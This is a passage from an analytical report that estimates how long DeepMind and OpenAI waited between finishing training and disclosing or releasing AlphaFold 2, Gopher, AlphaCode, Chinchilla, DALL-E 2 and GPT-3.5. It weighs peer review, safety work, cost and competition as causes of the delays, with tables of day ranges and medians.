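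Training was short compared with the 328 days that followed. Jumper and colleagues report about one week for the main stage and four more days for further training, on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. They did this twice. The first network predicted shapes for 355,993 sequences with unknown structures, and a new network then learned from a mix of those predictions and real structures. The two rounds add up to about 22 days, or about 7% of the 328 days. Adding the time for the predictions fits the "few weeks" in DeepMind's announcement.

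DeepMind had worked on AlphaFold for four years and discarded a great many training runs before the final one, so the length of that run is a poor measure of the research behind it. But once the network existed, training it again would have taken less than a month.

Peer review took only 62 of the 227 days between the announcement and the release. For most of that time DeepMind had not yet submitted the paper. The paper contains some evidence of what the team was doing. The researchers tested AlphaFold 2 on 10,795 protein chains from a copy of the public database that they downloaded on 15 February 2021, so this analysis was unfinished eleven weeks after the announcement. They removed parts of the network one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also trained the models a little further so that the models would produce an additional estimate of their own accuracy.

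DeepMind also had to make the program practical for other people. At CASP14, it had run the network several times on each protein with small random variations. It later found that a single run was almost as accurate and eight times faster. On one graphics processor, the time fell from 9.2 minutes to 1.1 for a protein of 384 amino acids, and from 18 hours to about two for a protein of 2,500. The published code also used a newer compiler, which made it notably faster than the contest version.

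In November DeepMind also invited biologists to write in if AlphaFold might help their work, and it was already studying particular diseases with a few specialist groups. DeepMind later said it had consulted more than 30 outside experts before the release, on security and ethics as well as biology. Concern about misuse may therefore have affected the timing, but unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, DeepMind never gave it as a reason for waiting. The paper also lists several patent applications. Companies usually file these before disclosing an invention, but nothing on record shows that they delayed the code's release.

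DeepMind had posted a preprint for AlphaZero. If it had also posted one when it submitted the AlphaFold 2 paper, outsiders could have read the details of the method 65 days sooner. Posting the code that day would have made the program available sooner too.

### Did RoseTTAFold hasten the release?

Some researchers suspected that DeepMind published in July 2021 because of RoseTTAFold, a rival program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. The group had built it using ideas DeepMind outlined at the conference, and posted a preprint in mid-June 2021, about six and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. *Science* published the reviewed version on 15 July, the same day that *Nature* published the AlphaFold 2 paper. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than earlier public programs, and biologists could use it for free.

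The RoseTTAFold preprint can't have prompted DeepMind to write its paper. Jumper and colleagues' paper lists 11 May 2021 as the date *Nature* received it, about five weeks before the preprint appeared. In November 2020, before RoseTTAFold existed, DeepMind had already promised a paper.

The rival may have affected DeepMind's release plans. On 18 June, a few days after the preprint, Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the AlphaFold paper was under review and that open-source code and broad free access would follow. DeepMind had not promised as much in its November announcement. It may have decided to publish the code since then for unrelated reasons, or it may already have offered the code to *Nature* with the manuscript. Still, the timing of the tweet suggests that DeepMind wanted biologists to know that AlphaFold was coming.

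*Nature* also published the paper unusually quickly, three days after accepting it, compared with 36 days for the AlphaFold 1 paper. At the earlier pace, it would have come out on 17 August, about a month later. *Nature* had its own reason to hurry, because *Science* was about to publish a competing paper.

Neither team appears to have made a dated statement that settles whether RoseTTAFold hastened AlphaFold's release. DeepMind could have heard about Baker's work before the preprint, since the leading groups in this field know each other well. On the dates alone, RoseTTAFold may have brought the release forward by a few weeks and perhaps led DeepMind to share the code more freely, but DeepMind was already well on the way to publishing.

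RoseTTAFold is better evidence of how little a developer needs to disclose before others can follow. Baker's group worked from a talk, a short abstract and a diagram, and had long experience of the problem. As Kryshtafovych and colleagues note, the group soon went beyond copying by using such methods to predict how several proteins fit together. DeepMind had left that for a future system.

### The licences

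Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold's code and weights as available under an open-source licence. At first, only the code had such a licence, which let anyone use, change or sell it. The licence for the weights prohibited commercial use until January 2022, when DeepMind switched to one that requires only that users give credit.

The difference mattered most to drug companies, which often want to study proteins they have not made public. From July 2021 they could read and adapt the code, but they could not lawfully use DeepMind's weights in commercial research for another six months. They could have trained their own weights, since the data were public and the computing was modest. But DeepMind had published the program for making predictions and not the one for training, so they would have had to write part of the software themselves. The wait from announcement to usable weights was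 seven and a half months for a university laboratory and about fourteen for a company.

### Publishing the predictions

DeepMind released some of AlphaFold's predictions long before it released the program itself. In March 2020, it published predicted structures for several proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, which experimenters had not yet worked out. This was more than eight months before it announced AlphaFold 2 and sixteen months before it published the code. Experimenters later found the structure of one of these proteins, ORF3a, and DeepMind reported that its prediction had been highly accurate.

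The March predictions probably came from an early version of AlphaFold 2. CASP ran its own coronavirus exercise in 2020, in which research groups worked together on ten of the virus's most difficult proteins, and Jumper and colleagues describe their CASP14 system as an update of the one they used there. If the March predictions did come from AlphaFold 2, outsiders had samples of its work before CASP14 began, but they had no good way to judge those samples because the proteins' true shapes were unknown and the new system had no public track record.

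Publishing outputs works well for proteins because a predicted structure is useful on its own. A biologist can download the file and plan an experiment with it without running the model. There are a great many known proteins, but a developer with enough computers can predict structures for all of them. OpenAI's published GPT-2 samples could not replace the model because most users want text on subjects they choose themselves. The AlphaGo teaching tool, a collection of openings, came closer, but players soon reach positions that no such collection covers.

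On 22 July 2021, a week after the AlphaFold 2 paper was published, DeepMind opened a free online database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. It started with about 350,000 predicted structures, covering nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms that biologists often study. In July 2022 DeepMind expanded it to about 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein then catalogued.

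The earlier work on speed made this much easier, even though DeepMind could spread the work over thousands of chips. At about one minute per protein, 200 million predictions would take a single graphics processor about 380 years, not counting the search for related sequences. With the contest settings, they would have taken eight times as long, or about 3,000 years.

After that, most biologists no longer needed to run AlphaFold 2, since they could look up the protein they were studying. Those who wanted the shape of a newly designed protein, or of one that a company was keeping secret, still had to run the program.

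## DeepMind's unreleased language models, 2020 to 2022

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, in December 2020. It published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in July 2021 but did not announce Gopher until 8 December 2021, and it never let outsiders use the model. Over the next ten months, it described five more systems in papers without releasing any of them: AlphaCode, Chinchilla, Flamingo, Gato and Sparrow.

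### Gopher's unannounced year

Gopher works much like GPT-3 but has 280 billion weights instead of 175 billion. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. The training took about 5 × 10^23 operations by the formula used above for GPT-3, which is 1.6 times as many as for GPT-3.

The end of Gopher's training is easier to date than GPT-3's because *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives both a model date and the months of training. Gopher's model card, a standard form proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) for stating a model's purpose and intended users, gives the model date as December 2020. An appendix on computing and carbon emissions reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020.

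That is just over 38 days, so a run that began on 1 November could have ended on 9 December at the earliest. Any run within those two months had ended by 31 December. The wait until disclosure was therefore between 342 and 364 days, and probably nearer 342, because DeepMind was still collecting the web pages and code in November and had to filter them before training. OpenAI had waited at most 210 days to disclose GPT-3, so DeepMind waited at least four months longer.

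Rae and colleagues don't explain the wait, but their paper shows some of what DeepMind did in the meantime. They tested Gopher and five smaller models on 152 tasks. By their figures, all the tests of Gopher together used less than 1% as much computation as training it, which the training chips could have done in about seven hours at the same speed. Choosing the tests, writing the software and analysing the results must have taken people much longer. The researchers also fine-tuned Gopher for conversation and looked for ways to run such models with less computation, with little success. They found, too, that the low-precision number format they had used for the weights had kept many weights from updating properly during training.

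DeepMind was still working with Gopher in September 2021 or later. In one conversation printed in the paper, a user asks who won the women's US Open in 2021. Gopher names Naomi Osaka, but Emma Raducanu had won it that September, long after the training data ended.

DeepMind published two other papers on the same day, one on the risks of language models and one on a more efficient design. It may have held Gopher back until all three were ready, though it hasn't said so. The accompanying blog post, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), did not mention that the model was a year old, a fact that appeared only in the paper's appendices.

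### What outsiders did not know

The paper compares Gopher with GPT-3 on several exams, including MMLU and RACE. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and RACE tests reading comprehension with questions from school exams.

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Estimated human best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | 43.9% | 60.0% | 89.8% |
| RACE, middle school | 58.1% | 75.1% | 95.4% |
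| RACE, high school | 46.8% | 71.6% | 94.2% |

Gopher was already at least nine months old when Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many weights as GPT-3 but scored only about one point more on the high-school reading exam, at 47.9%. Anyone following the published results could reasonably have concluded that making models larger had almost stopped raising scores on this exam.

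A forecasting contest measures more directly what the public was missing. In September 2021, 73 forecasters competing for prizes predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score reached by AI would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. A straight line between the two predictions reaches Gopher's 60% in about December 2022, two years after DeepMind had finished training the model. The forecasters had little reason to expect more, since the best earlier score that Rae and colleagues list was 48.9%.

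The date of Gopher's MMLU test is not on record, so DeepMind may not have known the score for part of that year. The score may also be somewhat too high, because Gopher may have seen some of the questions in training. DeepMind had removed documents resembling some older tests from the training data, but it did not do this for MMLU.

Gopher beat the best published language model on 100 of the 124 tasks where a comparison was possible, but in high-school mathematics it scored 23.7% against the other model's 28.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Fortune (2021) reported on the day of the announcement that Gopher's advantage was greatest in specialised subjects such as science and the humanities. Outsiders had thus underestimated how well a language model could do on tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, but their view of its mathematical ability was about right.

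### How AlphaCode entered contests that had ended

AlphaCode writes programs to solve problems from programming competitions. DeepMind announced it in February 2022 and reported how it would have placed in ten contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 on Codeforces, a website where thousands of programmers compete at once.

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*) trained the system only on code and problems that were public by 14 July 2021, so its training data could not have included the December problems or their solutions. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a huge number of candidate programs, up to a million in some experiments. It discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, usually about 99% of the candidates. It then grouped the rest by their outputs on further inputs and submitted at most ten, starting with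 one from the largest group. Codeforces ran these against its hidden tests, as it does for human entrants.

Since the contests were over, DeepMind had to estimate how fast AlphaCode would have been. Codeforces deducts points for slow answers and wrong submissions, and AlphaCode's speed depends on how many chips it runs on. With simulated times, an average of 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode. The figure would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the largest possible one. Results also varied between contests, from 20.9% to 73.9%. It is fair to call AlphaCode about as good as the median contestant, but that depends on an assumption about its speed that a live contest would have tested.

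The contest dates do not establish when AlphaCode existed. DeepMind could have entered the 1 December contest weeks after it took place, and the last contest shows only that testing continued until at least 28 December. The data cutoff gives a firmer limit of 229 days between the end of training and disclosure, even if the announcement came on the last day of February. The true wait may have been only a few weeks.

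DeepMind published the competition problems it had collected, so other researchers could train and test their own models on them, but those researchers could not run AlphaCode. In August 2022, *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* noted that only DeepMind had supplied information about the system's performance. That December, *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* still described AlphaCode as unavailable "as an API or otherwise".

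### Chinchilla and the systems after it

DeepMind disclosed Chinchilla in March 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had trained over 400 smaller models to find the best balance between model size and training data for a fixed amount of computing. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, whereas the field had mostly just made models bigger. The computing used to train Gopher would have produced a better model at a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, confirmed this. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, already above the forecast for June 2023.

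Chinchilla must have finished training after Gopher, less than 16 months before its own paper, because DeepMind kept a more precise copy of the weights while training it to remedy the fault it had found in Gopher. This limit is only slightly better than what the model card and data cutoff provide. The card gives the date as March 2022, the month of the paper, and DeepMind reused the text it had collected for Gopher in 2020.

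Flamingo, which answers questions about images, followed in April 2022. In a checklist attached to *Flamingo* (2022), the researchers declined to supply code and data because both were proprietary. In May, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing video games and controlling a robot arm. Sparrow, a chatbot that could support its answers with Google search results, appeared in September in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), about two months before ChatGPT.

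| System | Training end | Disclosure | Wait before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 9–31 December 2020 | 8 December 2021 | 342–364 days |
| AlphaCode | After 14 July 2021 | February 2022 | At most 229 days |
| Chinchilla | After Gopher | March 2022 | Less than 16 months |
| Flamingo | Not established | April 2022 | Unknown |
| Gato | Not established | May 2022 | Unknown |
| Sparrow | Not established | September 2022 | Unknown |

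Gopher is the only one of the six models whose wait can be estimated within a narrow range, so its year-long wait cannot be taken as DeepMind's usual practice, and AlphaCode's wait was certainly shorter.

### Waits that have no end date

Like AlphaGo, these systems never reached general access, so that interval has no end date, but leaving them out would remove the longest waits from the record.

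Statisticians have the same problem in medical studies. If a patient is still alive when a five-year study ends, the researchers don't know how long that patient will live, but they know it is more than five years. They call this a censored observation. For an unreleased model, the equivalent is:

**Interval to general access > last date checked − training end**

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at least 699 days after Gopher finished training. Gopher was still not generally available, so its interval to general access is censored and given as "more than 699 days". Its interval to disclosure is complete, because DeepMind had already disclosed the model.

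Suppose that three of five models reach general access after 2, 4 and 14 months, and the other two are still closed when the count stops at 24 months. The average wait for the three released models is under 7 months. Counting the other two as 24 months raises the average to 13.6, which is still too low because their real waits are longer. The median, the middle value of the five, is 14 months however long the last two take. It is the safer figure as long as more than half the models have been released by the time the count stops.

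The comparison with patients is imperfect because every patient eventually dies, but a model may never be released. DeepMind wrote on Gopher's model card, "We will not make this model available publicly". A developer can change its mind, but by March 2022 Chinchilla was better and needed less compute to run, which left little reason to release Gopher. Gopher's true interval before release is probably infinite. A system that a developer neither released nor disclosed is missing from the record, so it can't be counted as a censored observation.

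### Why DeepMind published papers but not models

DeepMind's documented reasons for not releasing the models concern research and risk. In the model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla, DeepMind names its own researchers as the intended users and language model research as the main purpose. It also warns against building applications on the models without further work on safety and fairness. In DeepMind's tests, Gopher reproduced stereotypes about gender and occupation, and it produced more toxic text when given toxic text to continue. The risk paper published with Gopher describes 21 kinds of harm, including leaks of private information and deliberate misuse. For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues mention the risks of malware, cheating in job interviews and, in the longer term, systems that rewrite and improve themselves.

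These are good reasons not to put an unmodified model on the internet, but less convincing reasons to give no outsider access at all. Rae and colleagues themselves argue that developers can often reduce harms better after the main training run, and list monitoring and "controlled or staged release strategies" among the ways to do it. OpenAI had already tried both, with research partners for GPT-2 and an API for GPT-3. The stated reasons also don't explain why DeepMind took a year to announce Gopher, since an announcement without access would not have let anyone misuse it.

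Other explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from the circumstances, and DeepMind did not give them. One is the cost of serving a large model to the public, though this probably wasn't decisive, because DeepMind also withheld Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues said was much easier to use in applications because it was smaller. Commercial interest could also explain why DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2 and kept Gopher, since language models were close to Google's main business and protein prediction was not. But concern about harm would have led to the same two decisions, because a text generator is easier to misuse than a program that predicts protein shapes.

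DeepMind may also have wanted to avoid encouraging competitors, as some people at OpenAI wanted to with GPT-3. That could explain why DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for a year, but it is hard to reconcile with publishing the Chinchilla paper, which showed competitors how to get a better model for the same money.

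## DALL-E 2 and GPT-3.5 in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and let anyone sign up 175 days later, on 28 September. By then a rival company had published the weights of a comparable image generator, and this competition may be why DALL-E 2 had a shorter wait than GPT-3, which had a waitlist for 525 days. OpenAI had built two earlier image generators but released neither in full.

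### The first DALL-E and GLIDE

OpenAI announced the first DALL-E in January 2021. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 12 billion weights, trained on 250 million captioned images from the internet. It works much like a language model. A smaller network compresses each picture into 1,024 tokens, and the large model learns to continue a caption with the tokens of a matching picture.

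The code linked in the paper covers only the smaller network, which can compress and rebuild a photograph but can't make a picture from a caption. OpenAI never opened the large model to the public, so its interval to general access is censored, like Gopher's. At least 668 days had passed since the announcement when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's later posts often call DALL-E 2 "DALL·E", and a reader who confuses it with the original DALL-E would put the wait for general access at about 20 months instead of six.

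GLIDE followed in December 2021. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a caption. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) report in *GLIDE* that people found its pictures more realistic than DALL-E's 87% of the time, although GLIDE had only 3.5 billion weights. They kept this model private because it would have made convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce.

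OpenAI published a small version with 300 million weights, trained on different data from which the researchers had removed pictures of people and many violent images and hate symbols. They then tried to make this model produce such images and never got a recognisable human. Combined with an older public program, it produced some facial expressions and hateful imagery, but about as well as another public model already could.

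The published model was much weaker even apart from the missing people. Nichol and colleagues trained another model of the same small size on the full data and compared it with the large one using Elo ratings. By the formula used above for AlphaGo, people would find the small model's picture more realistic about 35% of the time. OpenAI never released the full GLIDE, though it had released the full GPT-2.

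### When DALL-E 2 finished training

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe DALL-E 2 in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. The system relies on CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers and gives similar numbers to a picture and a caption that match. One part of DALL-E 2 turns the numbers for a caption into numbers for a suitable picture. A second part, built like GLIDE, uses those numbers to generate a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more parts enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024.

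OpenAI trained these parts more than once. An appendix mentions a separate "production version", trained for longer on a larger set of images that were filtered for safety and appearance. Users got this version, but most of the paper's measurements are of the other one. People found its images about as realistic as GLIDE's, preferring them 49% of the time, and much more varied.

OpenAI didn't publish when either version finished training. The best evidence for a latest possible date is that outsiders were testing the system before OpenAI announced it. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers in February to look for faults. If they had a finished model by the end of that month, training ended at least 37 days before the announcement. But the researchers may not have received access until later, and OpenAI may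 have continued training the model while they tested it.

The paper gives no data cutoff, which would set an upper limit on how long the model was held. That limit can instead be estimated from the paper's methods. Ramesh and colleagues trained the enlarging parts with two techniques that they credit to a December 2021 paper by Rombach and colleagues. If they learned the techniques from that paper, those parts can't have finished training before 1 December, 126 days before disclosure. This limit is less reliable than one based on a data cutoff, because the part that draws the picture may have been ready earlier and the production version had a somewhat different design. The table uses both estimates.

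| Event | Date in 2022 | Days since disclosure | Estimated days since training end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and first selected users | 6 April | 0 | 37–126 |
| Up to 1,000 new users a week | 18 May | 42 | 79–168 |
| Paid beta, with invitations for a million people | 20 July | 105 | 142–231 |
| General access | 28 September | 175 | 212–301 |
| API open to all customers | 3 November | 211 | 248–337 |
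| Publication of weights | Never | – | – |

The later dates are firm, but some sources disagree about the first. Kahn's *Move over, Photoshop* (2022) covered the announcement in *Fortune* on the morning of 6 April. An essay by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, dates the paper to 13 April, probably because it appeared on a preprint server that day.

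The timeline at the end of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) now dates the DALL-E 2 paper to March 2022 and GLIDE to November 2021, each a month too early. An archived copy of the post gives April and December. Every entry except the newest has moved back by one month, perhaps because the site stores each month as midnight on its first day and displays it in a time zone where it is still the previous day. Using the live page's dates would overstate the wait by several weeks. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) confirms that the waitlist ended on 28 September.

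### Safety work before the end of training

OpenAI took some precautions before the release interval began. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how researchers trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images in the training data. They set the classifiers to err toward removing too many images, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of them harmless.

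This had a side effect. Asked for "a ceo", a test model trained on the filtered images drew almost only men. The filters had cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and those containing "man" by 6%, possibly because the original collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often. OpenAI corrected for this by making some of the remaining images count for more in training:

**Weight of an image = probability that it is from the unfiltered set / probability that it is from the filtered set**

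A classifier estimated the two probabilities. If it gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as though it appeared four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of their original values.

OpenAI also found that earlier internal models sometimes copied training images. In a test with 50,000 captions from the training data, a few hundred of the results were true duplicates, nearly all of them simple graphics that appeared many times in slightly different forms. The researchers removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the images. A model trained on the remaining images copied nothing in the same test, and people slightly preferred its pictures.

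A developer that cleans its data before training has less to fix afterwards, so its release interval may look short in comparisons even if it spent as long on safety as a developer that did the work after training. Cleaning data beforehand doesn't explain why OpenAI held DALL-E 2 back once it was trained.

### Safety work after training

The February testers mainly advised OpenAI to begin with trusted users only, and it did. Vox contrasts this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had sold to selected companies while academics were still studying its biases. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, had told Vox in 2021 that this order of sale and study might need to change for future models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) traces the company's outside testing of major releases to DALL-E 2. "Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system fail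 or cause harm.

OpenAI tightened the rules further while the first users were trying the system. It asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces. By July it was rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for public figures' likenesses, and it had added techniques to stop the system from producing real people's faces. The content rules banned violent, sexual and political pictures, including ballot boxes and protests. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), an NPR report, found a gap in these rules, as the system would not draw blood but would draw "red liquid".

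That summer OpenAI also changed how DALL-E 2 pictured people when a request didn't mention race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI said it made the change "at the system level". Researchers noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to requests, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. If they were right, OpenAI didn't need to retrain the model and could have made the change in days or weeks.

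### From 400 users to three million

Vox reported that about 400 people could use DALL-E 2 at first, including OpenAI's employees and board members. OpenAI later put the number at 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, presumably excluding its own staff.

Six weeks in, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that these users had made over three million images. Automatic checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged ones as violations:

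**0.05% × 30% = 0.015%, or at most 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images**

The rate is low, but it describes users whom OpenAI had chosen as trustworthy and who knew they might lose their accounts. It also leaves out anything the filters blocked or the checks missed. By September, users were making two million images a day. If they had downloaded or shared them all, the same rate would mean up to 300 violations a day. OpenAI gave no new rate in its July, September and November announcements, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the general public behaved worse than the first users.

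Jang announced that OpenAI would now admit up to 1,000 people a week, or about 9,000 by 20 July. On that day, OpenAI promised in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) to invite a million people within weeks, which would have taken 19 years at the old pace. OpenAI attributed its confidence to the improved filters and face rules, but better filters alone hardly explain so large a jump.

Money and computing capacity explain more of it. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI had worried its servers might fail if too many people used the system at once, and that it limited early users to 50 images a day. Under the July terms, a user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit was good for four images, so the free allowance fell from about 1,500 images a month to 60 after the first month, and an extra image cost about three cents.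 According to OpenAI's own timeline, the pricing "enabled onboarding over 1 million users".

DALL-E 2 had 1.5 million users by 28 September. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported over three million on 3 November, when other companies could start building the system into their own products.

### Did rivals hurry OpenAI?

People who couldn't get into DALL-E 2 soon had alternatives. DALL-E mini, by Boris Dayma and several collaborators, was free but far less capable. It became a craze in June, when people used it to draw things like Pikachu as a pug, according to Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022). Midjourney, a small company with a much better generator, opened its beta to the public in mid-July, about a week before OpenAI began inviting a million people to use DALL-E 2.

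Stable Diffusion, from the start-up Stability AI, made the biggest difference because anyone could run it at home. Casper and colleagues note that Stability AI planned to give approved applicants the weights on 22 August, 138 days after OpenAI disclosed DALL-E 2, but that someone leaked them a few days earlier. The public had waited 189 days for a downloadable equivalent of GPT-2 and more than two years for one the size of GPT-3.

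Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers there were excited to get DALL-E 2 out because they saw others catching up. He was describing some of his colleagues, not a company decision, but his account is better evidence of a competitive motive for the April announcement than the dates alone.

Timing is the only evidence that competition prompted OpenAI to expand access to DALL-E 2 in July. OpenAI had said in May, before DALL-E mini became popular, that it hoped to admit people faster, and Stable Diffusion's weights weren't public yet in July. Midjourney opened so soon before OpenAI's beta that OpenAI had probably prepared most of the beta by then, including the payment system. DALL-E mini may have shown OpenAI how many people wanted such a tool, though OpenAI didn't mention it as a reason for the expansion.

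Competition is a more plausible cause of the September change. OpenAI dropped the waitlist 37 days after the planned release of Stable Diffusion, when the waitlist no longer kept anyone with a suitable computer from using an image generator. With GPT-2, OpenAI had stuck to its schedule for 75 days after others published a copy. But in September it mentioned only better filters and new ways of detecting misuse. It had already admitted half a million more people than it promised in July, so the waitlist may have been nearly empty. Competition could have brought general access forward by some weeks, but it is hard to argue for much more than that.

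Casper and colleagues focus more on how OpenAI affected its rivals. They knew of no clear case of someone getting particularly offensive pictures from DALL-E 2, and they describe Reddit users who tried and lost their accounts. Users could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter, and people were soon using the model to make pornography, some of it showing real people without their consent. Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible because the company had proved that such a system was possible and published many of the details. They report that Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main inspiration.

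Stable Diffusion's basic method came from the December 2021 paper by Rombach and colleagues, and OpenAI took techniques for DALL-E 2 from the same paper. It was public more than three months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Stability AI would have had less proof that people wanted such a product, but it would still have had the method.

Casper and colleagues also complain that OpenAI's report on the risks of DALL-E 2 barely considered imitators. In a passage of the report quoted by Vox, OpenAI warned that the demonstration "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". OpenAI therefore foresaw the problem, at least in general terms, and went ahead. Its restrictions kept its own model from causing much visible harm, but after August they did little to limit what people could do with image generators in general.

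### GPT-3.5 and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the announcement, it said it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. If "early 2022" means January to March, training ended 244 to 333 days before the launch. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept GPT-3.5 unreleased for most of a year.

GPT-3.5 was a family of models. By the spring of 2022, OpenAI was selling access to one of them, text-davinci-002, through its API, which no longer had a waitlist. OpenAI probably held the first model in the family for a few months at most before making it generally available.

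Few people noticed at the time, because OpenAI listed the new models under the name GPT-3. Its November post about the DALL-E API mentions GPT-3, Codex (a model for writing code) and a tool for comparing texts, but not GPT-3.5. A customer could have used a GPT-3.5 model for half a year without seeing the name GPT-3.5. OpenAI added another of these models, text-davinci-003, to the API on 28 November, two days before it released ChatGPT.

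The 244 to 333 days also include the time OpenAI spent training ChatGPT further on conversations, with people writing sample answers and ranking the model's own, and building a free website for it. OpenAI didn't publish the date this second stage ended, so it is unknown how long the finished chatbot waited for release. The interval is correct as a count from the end of the main training run, but it measures how long OpenAI took to turn a model into a popular product. For most of that time, outsiders could already use a closely related model.

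Anyone in a supported country could sign up for ChatGPT without a waitlist on the day OpenAI announced it. DALL-E 2 had become generally available 175 days after OpenAI disclosed it, and GPT-3 after 539 days.

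## The intervals on one scale, and their use as a baseline

Of the 17 systems in the table below, DeepMind and OpenAI opened six to the general public. Each of the six took between seven months and two years to become publicly available. As far as the record shows, no outsider ever used the other eleven.

Each cell gives the fewest and most days that could have passed since the main training run ended. "Unknown" means the available dates set no useful limit.

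| System | Disclosure | First outside use | General access | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015 version) | At least 114 | Never | Never | Never |
| AlphaGo Zero | At least 35 | Never | Never | Never |
| AlphaFold 1 | 123–260 | 533–670 | 533–670 | 533–670 |
| AlphaStar | At least 36 | Never | Never | Never |
| GPT-2 (full model) | 14–410 | About 91–487 | 278–674 | 278–674 |
| GPT-3 | 61–210 | 75–224 | 600–749 | Never |
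| AlphaFold 2 | 175–334 | 402–561 | 402–561 | 402–561 |
| First DALL-E | Unknown | Never | Never | Never |
| Gopher | 342–364 | Never | Never | Never |
| GLIDE (full model) | Unknown | Never | Never | Never |
| AlphaCode | At most 229 | Never | Never | Never |
| Chinchilla | At most 477 | Never | Never | Never |
| DALL-E 2 | 37–126 | 37–126 | 212–301 | Never |
| Flamingo, Gato, Sparrow | Unknown | Never | Never | Never |
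| GPT-3.5 (as ChatGPT) | 244–333 | 244–333 | 244–333 | Never |

A few rows depend on which events are counted. AlphaFold 2's figures start from its main run. If they started from the version DeepMind improved during the contest, the wait before disclosure would fall to 101–196 days. The public code for AlphaFold 1 worked only on the contest's proteins, so counting it as general access is questionable. DALL-E 2's figures exclude the safety testers OpenAI invited in February 2022. The last row ends with ChatGPT, although customers could use a closely related model months earlier.

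### Medians and rankings

Most of the waits are known only as ranges, but these still set limits on the median. The true median must lie between the median of the shortest possible waits and the median of the longest possible waits.

| Event | Systems counted | Possible waits, in days | Median lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 12 with at least one limit | 0–477, three with no upper limit | 49 and 349 |
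| First outside use | 6 | 37–670 | 168 and 410 |
| General access | 6 | 212–749 | 340 and 616 |
| Weights published | 3 | 278–674 | 402 and 670 |

The last three medians, for outside use, general access and weights, cover only the systems that reached each stage. Across all 17 systems, the median wait for each is "never", because more than half never reached it.

The order of the systems depends on the column. GPT-3 reached its first outside users sooner than AlphaFold 2 did but reached the general public later, wherever the true dates fall within their ranges. DALL-E 2 reached the public quickly, but its weights, like Gopher's, are unavailable. Gopher had the longest wait before disclosure that anyone can establish, at least 342 days. GPT-2 can't be ranked in that column because its range overlaps with every other system's.

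### What caused the waits

| Cause | Clearest case | What it delayed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | AlphaGo: *Nature* had the paper for 77 of the 110 days after the last game | Disclosure | Dates printed on the paper |
| Misuse analysis | GPT-2: 264 days of staged release | The full model | OpenAI's stated reason |
| Engineering and cost | AlphaFold 2: DeepMind made it about eight times faster | Outside use | The published paper, though not how long the work took |
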